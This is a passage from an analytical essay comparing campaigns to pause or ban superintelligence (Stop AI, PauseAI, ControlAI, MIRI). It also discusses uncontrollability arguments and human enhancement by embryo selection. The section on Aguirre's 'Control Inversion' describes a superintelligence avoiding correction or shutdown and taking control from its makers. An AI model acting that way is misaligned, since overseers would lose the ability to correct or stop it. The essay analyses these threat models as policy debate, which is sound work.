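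Even sympathetic readers criticised the 99% figure. One commenter objected that only a fringe minority of people worried about AI believe it, and that putting it in bold red type made the group easy to dismiss. The organiser broadly agreed with the criticism of the press release, and had already called such estimates "a lousy epistemic process".

### What "forever" requires

No experiment can show that something will stay safe forever, because experiments last a limited time. A bridge that has stood for two centuries may still fall tomorrow. The first premise is therefore true, but it applies equally to bridges, vaccines and the tool AI that Stop AI would partly allow. It also applies to a world without superintelligence, since nobody can show that humans will never destroy themselves with something else.

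Stop AI can reply that the stakes are different. After a bridge collapses, people can inspect other bridges, but after extinction nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. This is a good reason to demand far more evidence of safety for a superintelligence than for a bridge, but not to demand certainty. A small enough chance of even a terrible loss can be worth taking, particularly if the alternative is also dangerous. Every course of action, including the ban, carries some chance of extinction, so someone who refused any such chance would have to reject them all.

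The October 2024 post contains a more reasonable standard. The organiser would be satisfied by a sound model that keeps the long-term risk "below some reasonably tiny % threshold". A developer could in principle meet that threshold, so the organiser's "never" becomes a prediction that nobody will, which could be wrong.

### Yampolskiy's case for uncontrollability

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has spent years collecting reasons to think that nobody can control a superintelligence, and the organiser cites his list. His book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) collects much of this work. He compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine and argues that a "perpetual safety machine" can't exist either.

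One of his arguments is a paradox. If an AI that is supposed to obey every order is told to disobey, it disobeys whether or not it follows the order, so no AI can obey every possible order. That is true but doesn't matter much in practice, because nobody needs an AI that can follow contradictory instructions. A machine could reply that the order makes no sense and still switch off when told to.

A more serious argument comes from the theory of computation. Suppose a checker could correctly determine whether any given program would ever do harm. We could take some harmless program P and write a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when P finishes, so we could use the checker to determine whether P finishes. The same method would work for any other program. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this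 for all programs, so the checker can't exist.

This establishes that no single method can sort every possible program into safe and unsafe, but it leaves open whether a particular program can be proved safe. A program that prints "hello" and stops will clearly do no harm. A less trivial example is seL4, an operating system core of around 10,000 lines of code. Its makers proved mathematically that the code does what its specification requires, which they could do because they wrote it with the proof in mind. A developer can reject any design that is too hard to check.

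The impossibility of proving safety for arbitrary systems therefore doesn't rule out proving it for systems that people design to be checkable. But it is unclear whether anyone could build a superintelligence that way. Developers train today's leading models instead of writing them line by line, and the result is an enormous collection of numbers that nobody fully understands. Nobody knows how to state "does not harm humanity" precisely enough to prove something about it, either. And a proof covers only a mathematical description of the world, so it can't rule out ways of doing harm that the description omits.

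One proposal is to have a powerful AI write both a program and a proof that the program is safe. People would not need to understand the proof, because a short, simple program can check each step. This would address much of Yampolskiy's worry that humans cannot follow the reasoning of something far cleverer than they are, but humans would still have to solve the problem of defining "safe" themselves.

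Yampolskiy also argues that people can't predict a superintelligence, since anyone who could foresee each of its decisions would have to be as intelligent as it is. But people may not need to predict every decision. A beginner can't predict which moves a chess program will choose, but knows that it will win and that it will play only legal moves, because the software permits no others. Developers would need equally firm limits on a system acting in the real world, where a clever opponent has many more ways around the rules than in chess.

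### Aguirre's "Control Inversion"

Anthony Aguirre's paper *Control Inversion* (2025) relies less on theorems. He says that people have meaningful control of an AI if they can understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. He argues that a superintelligence developed along present lines would leave them with none of these abilities, and that power would pass from its makers to the machine.

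He gives three reasons. The first is that humans would be trying to control a system that resists them and is faster and better at strategy. A system with almost any goal has some motive to avoid correction or shutdown, because either would stop it from reaching the goal. This argument assumes that engineers can't remove the motive, which has been neither proved nor disproved for a system this capable.

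The second is a mismatch in speed and complexity, which would remain even if the AI meant well. Aguirre compares the humans in charge to a chief executive who lives far more slowly than the staff. In the time the executive takes to read one report, the staff make thousands of decisions, and soon they are running the company whether or not they are loyal. This seems right about any superintelligence that works at full speed on important matters. But it only shows that humans would lose control, and loyal staff might still run the company well. The 2025 Statement calls for superintelligence to be both safe and controllable, and this argument is mainly about control.

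Aguirre's remaining reason is that companies and countries racing each other will hand decisions to their AIs, because a rival who waits for human approval falls behind. This is a strong argument against building superintelligence now but a weak one for never building it, because an effective ban would end the race, and anyone who later considered lifting it could take their time.

Aguirre is nonetheless in the "not yet" camp. *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, predicts that AI will become "inscrutable and uncontrollable", but calls for a stop only until people have had "a necessary safety conversation". Evidently a writer can believe that superintelligence is uncontrollable without supporting a permanent ban, though it is hard to see what the conversation would achieve if the prediction is right.

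### How small yearly risks add up

The organiser's claim that failures accumulate is really a claim about arithmetic. Let p<sub>t</sub> be the chance that a superintelligence causes a catastrophe in year t, given that it has not caused one before. The chance that humanity gets through n years is

S(n) = (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − p<sub>n</sub>)

The table shows this for three patterns of risk that all start at about 1% a year. The figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

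| Chance of catastrophe each year | Survival after 100 years | Survival after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 37% | 0.004% |
| Falling slowly: 1 in 101 in the first year, 1 in 102 in the second, and so on | 50% | 9% |
| 1% at first, halving every ten years | 82% | 82% |

The organiser is right if the risk stays constant, even at a much lower level. At 0.01% a year, disaster would take longer to arrive, but the chance of escaping it would still shrink towards zero over time.

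The slowly falling risk is perhaps the most surprising, because humanity's chance of surviving still goes to zero even though the risk declines every year. Humanity has a chance of lasting forever only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total. A risk that halves every decade meets this condition, because each decade adds only half as much danger as the one before. The case for "never" thus depends on whether the risk keeps falling fast enough.

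Risk might fall quickly if a superintelligence that had behaved well for some time helped people build better safeguards, or if most of the danger lay in the first few years, while its makers were still learning how it would behave. It might stay level or rise if developers kept replacing the system with stronger versions, since each new version could bring back the dangers of the first. The organiser's argument about natural selection, if correct, is another reason to expect the risk to persist.

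Even the best row in the table leaves an 18% chance of catastrophe, which hardly anyone would accept. But if people waited until the risk started at 0.01% a year, and it still halved every decade, the total risk over all future time would be about 0.2%. This illustrates the "not yet" position, that delay is worthwhile because it lowers the starting risk.

A fair comparison would also count the risks that remain under a ban. If the combined risk of extinction from nuclear war, engineered diseases and everything else were a constant 0.1% a year, humanity would have only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years without superintelligence. A superintelligence that removed most of those dangers could be worth some risk of its own. Stop AI's argument leaves this out because it considers the risk over all time only for a future with superintelligence.

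### What could change a holder's mind

Someone who wants a permanent ban only for Stop AI's main reason shares the engineer's fear of losing control, but thinks the engineer's condition for lifting the ban can't be met. Several kinds of evidence might persuade her that it can. Researchers could build increasingly capable systems and still be able to prove the limits of each one. Teams paid to break those limits could fail for years. Developers could show that a system's successors kept its safeguards, which would address the fear that every new version starts the risk again. A long record of safety in weak systems would count for less, because a system might behave well only while people could stop it.

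None of this evidence would persuade someone who takes "forever" literally, because all of it is finite. She would first have to accept a threshold, as the organiser does. Until then, her "never" doesn't depend on any fact about AI, since she could say the same of any machine that might conceivably kill everyone.

Some members of Stop AI would probably want the ban to continue even if safety were proved, because a proof would not answer their other objections. The proposal also includes the humanist line that human thought should "always remain at the forefront of intelligence". Kaufmyn told Morgan that for her the problem is corporations "running the world", and that she wants people to stand up to billionaires who build dangerous technology against their wishes.

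The proposed agency would make it hard for any such evidence to have an effect, because its members must believe that control is impossible. An official who found a proof of safety convincing would no longer be qualified to judge it.

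## PauseAI and ControlAI: campaigns for a ban with conditions

The campaign groups PauseAI and ControlAI both started in 2023. They want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, mainly because it could cause human extinction. PauseAI is a network of volunteers in more than 15 countries who hold protests and write to politicians. ControlAI grew out of the AI startup Conjecture. Its staff brief legislators and have reached more than 400 in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. Transformer notes that the group doesn't organise demonstrations.

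Both groups' slogans are misleading about how permanent a ban would be. PauseAI's policy could keep superintelligence illegal forever, though "pause" sounds short. ControlAI's 2024 plan includes a stage in which people prepare to build very powerful AI under human control, which its calls to "prohibit" superintelligence don't suggest.

### PauseAI: a pause that might never end

In its *FAQ*, PauseAI says it wants to ban more powerful general AI "until we know how to build provably safe AI" and until it is under democratic control. The group itself calls this a ban, but the ban is conditional and most AI systems would stay legal.

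PauseAI (2024) detailed its terms in a policy proposal that October. Every member of the United Nations would sign a treaty creating an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The agency would approve large training runs and decide which models companies could release. Nobody could train a general AI more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety could be guaranteed. A model would count as more powerful if it had over 10<sup>12</sup> parameters (its adjustable numbers), took over 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, or looked likely to outperform GPT-4. Companies passed that level long ago, so those terms would now block every new frontier model.

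In February 2025, PauseAI reworded its headline demand. It dropped the mention of GPT-4 and asked for a "temporary pause" on training the most powerful general systems, with the same two conditions (PauseAI, 2025). The word "temporary" expresses only a hope that somebody will meet the conditions, since the demand sets no time limit.

The October 2024 proposal also says that the alignment problem may be unsolvable, and that "in that case, we should never allow training of such systems". PauseAI is therefore closer to Stop AI than their names suggest. Stop AI is already convinced that nobody can make a superintelligence safe, while PauseAI leaves the question to researchers. The pause would continue for as long as researchers failed to solve the problem, even if nobody declared it unsolvable.

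How long the ban lasted would depend on the standard of safety, which PauseAI has worded in several very different ways. The FAQ requires "provably safe" AI. The 2024 proposal requires in one place that people "know how to build them safely" and in another that safety be guaranteed. In 2026 two of the group's leaders, da Rui and Fournes, wrote in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that humanity should not build superintelligent systems "until or unless" it knows how to keep them safe and under control. If nobody can prove a superintelligence safe, as Mowshowitz believes, the FAQ's standard would make the ban permanent, but the others may not.

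The second condition is democratic control, which differs from the public buy-in required by the 2025 Statement. Even if the public were enthusiastic about a superintelligence owned by one popular company, PauseAI would still object, because it considers superintelligence too powerful for any single company or country to control. This partly answers people who fear that an obedient superintelligence would be controlled by the wrong people. But the proposal doesn't explain what democratic control would mean under a treaty that includes dictatorships.

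Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organisation PauseAI US, puts more weight on politics. In *Pause World*, she asks for the same kind of treaty and says that both the treaty and the pause could take many forms. She writes that people would afterwards ask how much AI they should build instead of how much they can. If the United Nations ran the treaty, she expects the democratic powers to provide democratic oversight and diplomacy to handle the rest. She thinks even a treaty between only the United States and China would represent the world's people better than the present race does. If voters kept answering "no more" to the question of how much AI to build, they would have a permanent ban in practice without anyone having to commit to one.

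### ControlAI: a prohibition with an unclear end

ControlAI's short message on its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, is that countries must prevent anyone, anywhere, from creating superintelligence. Someone who read only that message would probably put the group in the "never" camp.

But ControlAI's longer plan, *A Narrow Path*, has three phases. First, countries would pass laws and set up institutions to stop the development of AI that people can't control. If done well, this "should prevent anyone from developing artificial superintelligence for the next 20 years". Second, international bodies would keep the system from collapsing under rivalry between countries. Third, scientists would lay the foundations for "transformative AI under human control", including ways to measure intelligence and to engineer AI that is safe by design.

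The twenty years are an estimate of how long the first set of measures would work, not the length of the ban, which a government could keep in place afterwards. The last phase is better evidence of ControlAI's aims, because a group that wanted people to give up very powerful AI for good would have no reason to plan such a phase.

Whether "transformative AI" includes superintelligence depends on the definition. The 2025 Statement defines superintelligence by how well it performs cognitive tasks. ControlAI's home page defines it by power, as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI's lobbying strategy, uses a third definition: systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined. A machine that outperformed everyone at every cognitive task, but that a government could always overrule, would be a superintelligence under the Statement's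 definition but might not be under the home page's. ControlAI could therefore oppose superintelligence forever and still welcome that machine. This would reconcile the slogan with the plan, but it is an inference from the definitions, and ControlAI may not have intended it.

ControlAI's founder and chief executive, Andrea Miotti, argued for a treaty in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in the online magazine Persuasion on 24 June 2026. Miotti (2026) calls an international prohibition the only solution because there is "no technical solution in sight" that would keep humans in control. He points out that developers don't know how the systems they train work, and cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside a model.

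All of this concerns present knowledge, so it supports "not yet". But Miotti adds that even if one brilliant scientist solved the problem, nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead with a machine that could kill everyone. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, which argues for a different kind of agreement, makes the similar point that one friendly AI would not necessarily stop unfriendly ones. If this is right, a technical solution would not justify ending the prohibition altogether. Governments would have to replace it with a licensing system that permitted the safe design and still banned the others.

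The conditions that Miotti says make a ban enforceable may not last. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and most of the leading designs come from Nvidia. Large data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible from space. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. But Miotti warns that better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. He offers this as a reason to act quickly, though it is also a reason to doubt that a ban could be kept up for decades. The essay doesn't explain what governments should do once superintelligence no longer needs a huge data centre.

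The essay gives no condition or date for lifting the prohibition. The headline of Miotti's 23 September article in TIME, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, again concerned when to begin. The summary beneath it urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

### What the lawmakers signed

ControlAI's best-known success is persuading British politicians to support it publicly. Scores had done so by December 2025, when the Guardian covered the campaign, and the group now counts more than 125. But ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which they signed, does not mention a ban, and a politician who wanted nothing stricter than safety inspections could sign it. It says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

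More than 30 Canadian lawmakers also support the campaign. In the June 2026 essay, Miotti described the British and Canadian supporters as calling for "binding limits, up to a ban". This is accurate, but it leaves unclear how many of them wanted a ban.

A better test came in Britain that September. On the 8th Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI to prohibit superintelligence, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Several of them, including the Labour MP John McDonnell and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, had also signed the milder statement.

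An explicit ban thus attracted a little over half as many supporters as "binding regulation". The comparison exaggerates the drop, because ControlAI had much longer to collect signatures for the statement and also counted members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Still, some supporters of regulating superintelligence may well have been unwilling to outlaw it. The government said the bill was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the bill's next debate for 13 November, but bills of this kind rarely become law without the government's help.

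The draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, is much tougher than the statement. Its stated purpose is to "achieve and maintain" the prevention of superintelligence in Britain, and "maintain" suggests a lasting ban. Anyone who deliberately or recklessly develops a superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could be liable for £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Good intentions or compliance with a voluntary safety code would be no defence. The draft also outlaws automated AI research, which could lead to recursive self-improvement.

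ControlAI's definition of superintelligence in the draft matters more for the dispute about duration. It covers any system that can seriously damage national security by overpowering or getting around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition depends on what the system could do, whatever its makers intend. An AI that could defeat the army would be illegal even if it were perfectly obedient, so solving alignment would not be enough to make it lawful.

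But the definition would not cover a brilliant machine that had no means of defeating the state, so Parliament would not have to repeal anything to allow one. That might satisfy an engineer who fears only loss of control, but not the schoolteacher who fears for human purpose, because the machine could still do his thinking for him.

Sobel's own explanations mostly point to "not yet". He told Parliament that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control, which leaves open that somebody may learn how. The PoliticsHome article announcing the bill predicts that nobody will control a superintelligence built with "anything resembling today's technical methods". But Sobel also told the Guardian that he wanted a framework in which superintelligent AI "cannot be created", which on its own sounds permanent.

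ControlAI's endorsers are often more cautious than its slogan. On the campaign's home page, Aguirre writes that "if we're going to build superintelligent AI", we would need to make sure that it is safe, and Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, writes that "control must come first". In a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, Browne (2026) argued that all governments should be able to agree on a prohibition, because none has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. Their interests might change if somebody found a way to control it.

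In her endorsement of ControlAI, Mary Robinson supports an international agreement "in the absence of appropriate guardrails and public support" and hopes it will help make AI a force for good. She would apparently accept some forms of advanced AI if there were appropriate guardrails and public support, though she doesn't say that superintelligence is among them. Her remark about the 2025 Statement was also too short to show whether she would accept a safe superintelligence.

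### Why campaigners prefer "not yet"

PauseAI says that most of its members consider themselves techno-optimists, that many are involved in AI development, and that they found it painful to accept that AI might threaten humanity's existence. It compares AI to a new aeroplane whose engineers give it a 14% chance of crashing. That figure is the mean estimate of AI researchers; the median was 5%. People who refuse to board that plane would happily board a safer one. Under a permanent ban, these members would have to give up something they once looked forward to.

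Politicians are also easier to win over if the demand seems achievable. At PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the campaigners but asked them for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes conclude that politicians who are already convinced still need a reason to think that acting will not lose them votes. A politician presumably risks less by supporting a ban that might end than by renouncing a technology forever. However, *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* reports that many people don't find even a global pause politically palatable.

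Da Rui and Fournes give another reason for demanding a pause, which has little to do with its length. They think a movement needs one clear demand that volunteers can remember and defend. They describe the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe and would support something else if it worked better. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, also thinks a precise demand makes it harder for politicians with other aims to take over the movement. But a simple demand can omit the conditions attached to it. A call to action on his page asks Donald Trump to negotiate a "pause treaty" with Xi Jinping and mentions neither of PauseAI's conditions for ending the pause.

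Safety researchers matter too, because politicians listen to them. PauseAI relies on scientists such as Hinton, Bengio and Russell to persuade influential people that a halt is reasonable, and its proposed agency would meet regularly to discuss progress in safety research. On a "not yet" view, that research is what would allow the ban to end, so researchers have a reason to join the campaign. Yet Fournes says that people like Bengio deliberately keep some distance from PauseAI to protect a position in the middle ground. If some researchers already won't associate themselves with a conditional ban, a permanent one would probably drive away more.

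ControlAI gets many of the same advantages by not mentioning an end to the ban in its short messages. People who want a permanent ban approve of the word "prohibit", and a legislator who expects to lift the ban one day can approve too, since the slogan doesn't rule that out.

### What the wording costs

The obvious drawback of the word "pause" is that people expect something short. Opponents used the six-month letter of 2023 to mock anyone who worried about AI, and PauseAI's name leaves it open to the same mockery. Its policy goes far beyond a six-month break. PauseAI expects that training a superintelligence will eventually cost a few thousand dollars or less, and perhaps be possible on a home computer. To prepare for that, it wants governments to consider restricting the publication of better training methods, much as they ban illegal pornography, and limiting improvements in computer chips.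 Someone who joined to support a pause might not expect to be defending limits on all new chips twenty years later.

PauseAI deserves credit for writing this down, since any long ban would face the same problem. But the measures would also make the ban harder to end, because governments would have gained powers over chips and research that reached far beyond AI companies, and some officials would want to keep them.

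People can disagree about whether a condition has been met. If a company in 2040 presented a system that had passed every test for ten years but had no mathematical proof of safety, the company could quote PauseAI's request that people "know how to build them safely", and its critics could quote "provably safe". If the company then gave the United Nations a seat on its board, the two sides could argue about whether that was democratic control. The treaty agency would have to decide, and some of the governments behind it would expect to profit from its decision.

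The movement might also change its mind about the conditions. Da Rui and Fournes say one of the strongest objections to their work is that a mass movement could drift, polarise or become hostile to AI in general. They say they have designed PauseAI to prevent this. If they fail, the group will contain many people who never wanted superintelligence on any terms and who will have reason to insist that the conditions remain unmet.

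ControlAI doesn't have to defend a particular test, but a legislator will eventually ask how long the prohibition should last. Whether it answers "until it is safe" or "forever", it would disappoint some supporters.

The table lists the two groups alongside other organisations that want superintelligence stopped. One of these, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a nonprofit whose researchers wrote the 2025 draft treaty to postpone superintelligence.

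| Group | Demand | Stated duration | Condition for lifting | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Treaty against training more powerful general AI | "Temporary", with no date | Safety and democratic control | Extinction |
| PauseAI US | Treaty pausing frontier AI | A pause, length left open | Democratic oversight of how much to build | Reckless competition |
| ControlAI | National bans, then a global one | 20 years of prevention in the 2024 plan; silent in the June 2026 essay | None named in the June 2026 essay | Loss of control and extinction |
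| Future of Life Institute | Prohibition, in the 2025 Statement | Silent | Not before scientific consensus on safety and public buy-in | Several, from lost livelihoods to extinction |
| MIRI | Treaty postponing superintelligence | Potentially decades | Adequate safeguards | Extinction |
| Stop AI | Ban on AI smarter than humans | Permanent | None | Nobody can prove it safe forever |

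## MIRI's proposal: enhance human intelligence before building superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, doubts that ordinary researchers will meet the conditions for lifting a ban, as most campaigners assume they will. He wants governments to halt work on superintelligence for decades while biologists find ways to make people smarter. Those smarter people would then work out whether and how to build it. This is a "not yet" position, but the wait would last at least as long as a child takes to grow up.

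Some critics think Yudkowsky expects theorists to solve alignment on paper during a halt. He rejects this, and has summed up his message to humanity as "back off and augment". He discussed the idea with the podcaster Daniel Faggella in The Trajectory's *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his co-author, Nate Soares, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. They explain what smarter people could do about this on the book's website, in *Why would making humans smarter help?*

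### Why smarter people might succeed

Unlike Stop AI, Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the alignment problem is unsolvable, but they think researchers are nowhere near solving it and, worse, can't reliably tell whether they have. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who often felt sure they were about to make gold. Chemists could learn from the alchemists' mistakes, but the builders of a superintelligence would have to be right the first time.

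People a step or two smarter than Einstein might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they won't. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, long before anyone put a clock in orbit and saw the effect directly. People who could do this reliably would partly answer Dean Ball's objection that nobody can show a superintelligence to be safe without building one. They would still have to convince others, because the 2025 Statement requires a broad scientific consensus and most of the scientists in it would be less intelligent than they are.

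Einstein also spent his last decades on a unified theory of physics that never worked. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that this is why they want people better than Einstein. But they need people who are good at judging their own ideas. Geneticists are trying to predict intelligence test scores, and it is unclear how much better people with higher scores are at this kind of judgement.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't want to give the job to an AI, because an AI that could solve a problem too hard for the best humans would be smart enough to be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer. They expect modestly enhanced humans to care about other people from the start, since such humans would have the same kind of brain and the same emotions as everyone else.

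MIRI considers it "very uncertain" whether the plan would work, and recommends enhancement only as the most promising of several routes that avoid AI. It also doesn't think enhancement could replace a ban. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* compares enhanced humans racing an AI to cyborg horses, built with 1908 technology, racing a Model T. The enhanced researchers would need years or decades without competitors, so the AI companies would have to stop first.

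### What "premature" means in MIRI's treaty

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI wrote the draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The word "premature" in the title implies that a right time may come, and the conclusion refers to superintelligence "when eventually developed".

The halt would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues leave the exact test open but suggest some conditions. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over several years and an established consensus that their methods work on a superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or concentrated power. These conditions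 are far more specific than those in the 2025 Statement, but they don't include public buy-in.

The treaty does not include human enhancement. A government could sign it and also forbid anyone to alter an embryo, and the halt could end without any enhanced researchers if ordinary ones did well enough. A supporter of the treaty needs the enhancement plan only if they agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that ordinary researchers will probably fail.

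Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. They want a treaty that could last for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and leaders could end the halt sooner. They also think governments would want years to deal with the other problems, even if somebody solved alignment quickly.

The United States and China would lead the coalition. Its members would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the limit in PauseAI's 2024 proposal, and would monitor runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods. The drafters dislike this restriction but think it necessary, because the computing power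 needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three every year.

They admit that the agreement may not last as long as it should. Leaders who feared a secret project might abandon the treaty and build a superintelligence themselves, ending the halt before any of the conditions were met.

### Choosing the best of ten embryos

The method of enhancement closest to ordinary use is embryo selection. A clinic fertilises several eggs in the laboratory (in vitro fertilisation, or IVF), tests a few cells from each embryo, and transfers the embryo with the highest polygenic score. This score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of a great many genetic variants. The expected gain, compared with picking an embryo at random, is

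gain = m(n) × s

Here m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and s is the standard deviation of the predicted trait among siblings. For ten embryos, m is about 1.54.

IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the population. If a score explains a share R² of the variance in IQ, its predictions have a standard deviation of 15 × √R². Siblings differ less than strangers do, with only half the genetic variance, so

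s = 15 × √(R² / 2)

*Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) used a score that explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ among young Greek men. This makes s about 2.2 points and the gain from ten embryos about 3.4 points (1.54 × 2.2). In a simulation of ten embryos for each of 500 couples, the average gain was about 3 points. With five embryos, a more typical number, it fell to 2.5.

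Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated a much larger gain of 11.5 points for ten embryos, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post that discusses their table. They used the same arithmetic but set s at 7.5 points. By the second equation, this assumes a score that explains half the variance in IQ, and geneticists had nothing close to that in 2014. Shulman and Bostrom's figure is therefore a guess about what a very good future predictor could do, while Karavani and colleagues' figure is what a couple could have expected in 2019.

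Sources disagree on the limit to how good predictors can get. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, uses a ceiling of about 33%, taken from studies that compare people's common genetic variants. The sceptical blog post *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts it at 14%, based on a study of siblings. Comparing siblings removes many differences in upbringing that can look genetic, so the lower figure is more relevant to a couple choosing among their own embryos.

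| Source of the estimate | Variance in IQ explained | s, in IQ points | Gain from best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 score | 4.3% | 2.2 | About 3 |
| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, ceiling | 14% | 4.0 | About 6 |
| Gwern, ceiling | 33% | 6.1 | About 9 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, assumed predictor | 50% (implied) | 7.5 | 11.5 |

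One company has since reported a score that explains about 16% of the variance on a short reasoning test. By the same arithmetic, this would give a gain of about 6 points, after allowing for the score's weaker predictions within families. The company kept its method secret, so outsiders can't fully check the result.

Individual results vary widely around these averages. Karavani and colleagues also looked at height in 28 large families whose children had grown up. The child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five. Some embryos also fail to implant, and some pregnancies miscarry. Allowing for such losses and using the predictors available in 2016, Gwern estimated that the children of real patients would gain less than one IQ point.

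Even a gain of 6 points would not produce people smarter than Einstein, though it would make very high scores more common. IVF accounted for about 96,000 American births in 2023, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). If those children had an average IQ of 100, about 130 of them would score above 145. If the average were 106, about 450 would. The extra 320 could be useful in many fields, but they would be no more intelligent than people who already work on alignment.

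### Breeding in a dish, and editing

For larger gains, scientists would have to repeat the selection or change the genes directly. Carl Shulman described the first method, iterated embryo selection, in 2009. Technicians would pick the embryos with the best scores, take stem cells from them, turn those cells into sperm and eggs, combine these to make new embryos, and pick again. Shulman and Bostrom thought the new sperm and eggs might mature in six months or less. If each cycle added 3 points, ten cycles would add about 30 in roughly five years, although the gains would shrink as useful genetic variation ran out.

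Sparrow (2013) uses a blunter name for the method, *In vitro eugenics*, as the paper's title. The method would weaken the tie between parents and children, because technicians would need many donors to avoid inbreeding, and the final embryo might be only distantly related to the couple who raised the child. According to the EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, the main technical obstacle is making sperm and eggs from stem cells. Gwern guessed that the method was more than ten years away and would cost between $1 million and $100 million.

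Gene editing avoids the need for many embryos but has other problems. Each variant adds very little to intelligence, so an editor would have to make many changes without damaging anything else. Geneticists also often know only that a variant is correlated with higher scores, and changing it will do nothing if a neighbouring variant is the real cause. Edits may also work in only some of an embryo's cells. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it can't be sure that the rest were edited correctly.

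Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has done the most to connect this work to AI. He co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, a nonprofit that promotes genetic engineering of humans. He told Undark that AI is "pretty likely to completely destroy the world" and that he hopes a more intelligent generation will have a better chance of preventing this. His survey, *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, covers selection and editing methods that he considers plausibly feasible within two decades. It also discusses the problem of ensuring that an embryo has the right chemical marks on its DNA, which control which genes are active, as well as the right genes.

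In June 2025 his group brought about 100 people to a conference in Berkeley. One speaker, the biologist Max Berry, said that with good funding somebody could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. A month earlier, leaders of three professional societies for gene and cell therapy had written that understanding the risks would take "much more than a decade". Several startups had by then taken an interest in editing embryos. One of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out.

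Nobody has shown that any of these methods makes people more intelligent. Companies sell polygenic screening, but *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a review of the research, notes that it is not standard care and that professional societies consider it unready. The first child selected this way was born in 2020, so it will be years before anyone can compare such children's adult abilities with the predictions.

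### A ban that lasts until the 2060s

An embryo selected in December 2026 would be born by the autumn of 2027 and, if all went well, would be a newly trained researcher at 28, in 2055. If iterated selection took another ten years to develop, the first researchers it produced would start work around 2065. They would then need the years or decades that Yudkowsky and Soares want them to have. Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but nobody has a method that could make a good researcher smarter than Einstein.

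One commenter on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a post in favour of genetic enhancement, accepted that dramatic gains were possible but questioned whether there would be enough time to achieve them. The commenter could "barely see a route to a ban", let alone to one that would stop reckless groups for ten or twenty years.

The treaty's limit on training runs would become harder to enforce as training methods improved. If they kept improving threefold every year, the figure in MIRI's treaty paper, then after twenty years a developer would need about 3.5 billion times fewer operations for the same result. A laptop could then match in minutes what a run at the treaty's limit can produce today. The trend is unlikely to continue unchanged for that long, but the plan still depends heavily on the treaty's restrictions on research. Scher and colleagues think these could be enforced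 because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but many more would have them if enhancement succeeded.

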